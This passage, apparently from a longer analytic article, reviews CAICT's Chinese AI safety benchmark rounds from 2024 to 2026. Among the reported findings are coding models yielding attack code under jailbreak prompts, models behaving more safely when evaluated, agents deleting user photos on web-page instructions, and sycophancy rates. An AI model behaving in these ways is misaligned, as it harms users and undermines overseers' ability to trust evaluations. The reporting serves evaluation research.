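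The fourth-quarter round tested seven language models and nine multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, against various attack methods. ChinAI names one of the multimodal models, DeepSeek-VL-Chat, and notes that CAICT did not attribute scores to particular companies. According to Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* (2025), AIIA revised the benchmark during the year to address new challenges such as multimodality. CAICT describes both image-to-text and text-to-image tests.

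The seven language models are the closest match to the first round's eight, but a direct comparison still could not separate changes in the models from the effect of the attacks. The multimodal results are less comparable because graders must judge any pictures a model produces, and a harmless written question can become harmful when a user attaches a particular photograph.

### 2025: hallucination

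The first-quarter results for 2025, which CAICT published on 8 May, covered only hallucination, in which a model presents something false or unfounded as fact. CAICT's January 2026 report distinguishes two kinds:

- **Factual hallucination** conflicts with the outside world, as when a model gives the wrong year for an earthquake. Testers can check the reply against a reliable source or a prepared answer.
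- **Faithfulness hallucination** conflicts with what the user supplied. A model might summarise a rental contract and mention a clause that the contract does not contain. Testers compare the reply with the contract and the earlier conversation.

The January 2026 report gives hallucination rates above 10% for language models and above 30% for multimodal models. According to ChinAI's account of the report, all fifteen models in CAICT's hallucination results had rates above 10%, and the rates varied widely. Neither source links the figures to a particular round. The language-model figure most likely comes from the 2025 Q1 round, which tested only hallucination, but CAICT may have run other hallucination tests that year.

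A hallucination rate of 10% does not correspond to a Safety Score of 90%. The first round also counted accuracy, but on questions about subjects such as privacy and bias. Hallucination tests usually use questions that models are likely to get wrong, so a model that invents facts in 10% of its replies to them could do so much less often when asked about gender stereotypes. A model with a low hallucination rate could also give unsafe replies, such as accurate instructions for making a poison.

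CAICT also tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and were not included in the first round. In a test of DeepSeek's R1 conducted with the financial technology company Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of the reasoning processes involved sensitive categories, according to ChinAI. A grader who read only the final answers could miss this. CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attack. That means the rate tripled, but the percentage increase alone doesn't show whether it rose from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%, which would be much more worrying.

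### 2025: models that write code

In July 2025 CAICT released safety ratings for another fifteen models, all open-source models that write or process code. Nine were Alibaba's Qwen models, four were Zhipu's GLM models and two came from DeepSeek. CAICT published the full results on 24 November.

The test set had more than 15,000 items, about twice as many as the first round, all about code. CAICT built them from fragments of real open-source projects, then used attack prompts to turn them into malicious requests. The items covered nine programming languages, 14 task types and 13 attack methods. AI Safety in China describes three forms of test: writing code from a description, changing existing code, and explaining code. CAICT looked for both malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as help with malware.

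CAICT rated the models as follows:

| Risk level | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

The misuse results were poor. People without expert knowledge got working attack code in about a third of attempts, although most of the output needed changes before it could do real harm. The models refused fewer than half of the requests that used more advanced attack prompts and resisted only about half of the requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes. CAICT considered code explanation less open to misuse, though the models made errors there too.

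CAICT named the three developers but did not publicly match most of the results to models. Eleven models received a medium or high rating, and only six of the fifteen came from Zhipu or DeepSeek, so at least five of Alibaba's nine were among the eleven. This doesn't show that Alibaba's models were worse, because all six of the others could have received the same ratings.

The first round had no category for code, so it has no equivalent to these ratings. Its Safety Score was a share of replies, whereas a risk level depends on where CAICT sets the boundary between "low" and "medium". The same model could have received a high Safety Score in 2024 and a high-risk rating in 2025.

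CAICT's November 2025 report helps explain why CAICT spent so much effort on code. The report ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Severe and likely risks that already appear in current systems get high priority. Self-awareness and loss of control over a future general AI get medium-low priority because CAICT considers them unlikely in the near term, though it recommends long-term monitoring. The report does not discuss chemical or biological weapons. *AI Safety in China* finds this surprising, since CAICT's president had publicly stressed those risks, and the first round had included dangerous chemicals.

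### Did the scope shrink?

In his mid-2025 review, Ding criticised the "shrinking scope" of the benchmark's updates. He wrote that the April 2024 version had included topics such as anti-human tendencies, while the latest round covered only hallucination. He repeated the criticism in early 2026, after reading half of CAICT's January report.

In March 2026 he withdrew the criticism, writing in ChinAI that he had missed the detailed coding tests and so had been wrong to conclude that the scope had shrunk. He may have been too hard on himself about the original article. It appeared 36 issues before the correction, and the newsletter comes out at most about once a week, so he must have written it by early July 2025, the same month the coding results came out. Repeating the criticism is harder to excuse, since the full results had been public for weeks by then.

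The correction also goes further than necessary. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, published after it, takes the coding tests into account and still concludes that the 2025 results were narrower than the 2024 framework, because they covered only hallucination and code. That seems right about the range of subjects, which fell from twelve to two. Results on hallucination and code give little information about privacy, religious bias or how a chatbot treats a distressed user.

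Ding's correction is right about the depth of the work. With 15,000 items on code, CAICT could separate types of task and attack, which the first round's average of about 600 questions per category did not allow. Focusing on code also made sense by 2025, when many programmers were using these models. But CAICT published no new results on most of the first round's categories, so nobody could check whether the weaknesses found there had improved.

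### 2026: a wider framework and tests of agents

On 10 February 2026 CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which Concordia AI calls the most comprehensive overhaul so far. It keeps content safety, resistance to attacks and application safety, and adds three areas:

- **Frontier safety** covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.
- **Scenario safety** covers particular industries, such as energy, finance and transport.
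- **Emerging applications** covers agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks, and the platforms they run on.

CAICT's January report lists five dimensions instead of six: content, protection, application, scenario and frontier. It probably places agents under one of these. The report dates the new framework to 2025, so CAICT designed it before Chinese authorities issued a series of security warnings about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, in February and March 2026.

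The frontier items differ most from the first round and are the hardest to test. CAICT's report cites research in which some models behaved more safely when being evaluated. It describes methods other organisations have proposed, such as confusing a model about whether it is in training or in real use, or disguising a test of dangerous abilities as a routine task. Testers can also monitor a model's written reasoning alongside its answers. CAICT does not say that its benchmark uses these methods.

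The first results of 2026 covered on-device agents, which run on a user's device, such as a phone. Concordia AI reports that these systems seldom produced harmful content but that many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. For example, an agent might decline to write an insulting message but delete all of a user's photographs because a web page contained an instruction to do so. The first round graded written replies and could not have detected this weakness, so an agent built on a model with an excellent Safety Score could still fail in this way.

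CAICT also invited Chinese companies to register for assessments in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. ChinAI lists tests of coding models, platforms for developing large models and AI smartphones. Two others test how well agents automate security work and how much coding an AI system can do on its own, and seem to measure usefulness more than danger. They may be in the same programme because *anquan* means both safety and security.

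A company can show a certificate to customers, unlike an anonymous score. But unless CAICT also publishes the scores, outsiders may learn less about the product from a certificate, because a phone that barely meets a requirement could receive the same one as a phone that easily exceeds it.

Concordia AI pointed out that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the 2.0 framework, and that it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest. The third-quarter round, published on 5 November, tested sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, such as agreeing with a user who insists that antibiotics cure colds. It still did not test deception or loss of control.

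The 2026 Q3 round tested 26 models for sycophancy, the most models in any round with a known total. CAICT examined whether they kept to the facts, their own judgement and their principles, drawing on a 2026 framework for evaluating AI safety in industry and information technology. According to TMTPost's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026), the models gave in 9.4% of the time on average, and the worst model 25.5% of the time.

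Only one model had a sycophancy rate between 5% and 10%, the range that contains the average. Eleven models had rates below 5%, and fourteen had rates above 10%, including six at 15% or more. This gap suggests that developers can keep sycophancy low and that many had not done so.

CAICT may also soon have to fit its work in with a broader project. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities had started building a benchmark to address concerns including data leaks and hallucinations. CAICT's series already covers both, but its role in the new effort is unclear.

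The table lists the first round and the later rounds whose subject is known.

| Round | Published | Subject | Models | Scores named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Q1 | 10 April 2024 | Twelve risk categories | 8 language models | No |
| 2024 Q2 | 30 July 2024 | Red lines and social ethics | Not known | No |
| 2024 Q4 | Not known | Resistance to attacks | 7 language, 9 multimodal | No |
| 2025 Q1 | 8 May 2025 | Hallucination | Probably 15 | No |
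| 2025 coding tests | July 2025; in full on 24 November | Faulty and malicious code | 15 coding models | Developers named, most results anonymous |
| 2026 Q1 | By April 2026 | On-device agents | Not known | Probably not |
| 2026 Q3 | 5 November 2026 | Sycophancy | 26 | Not in TMTPost's summary |
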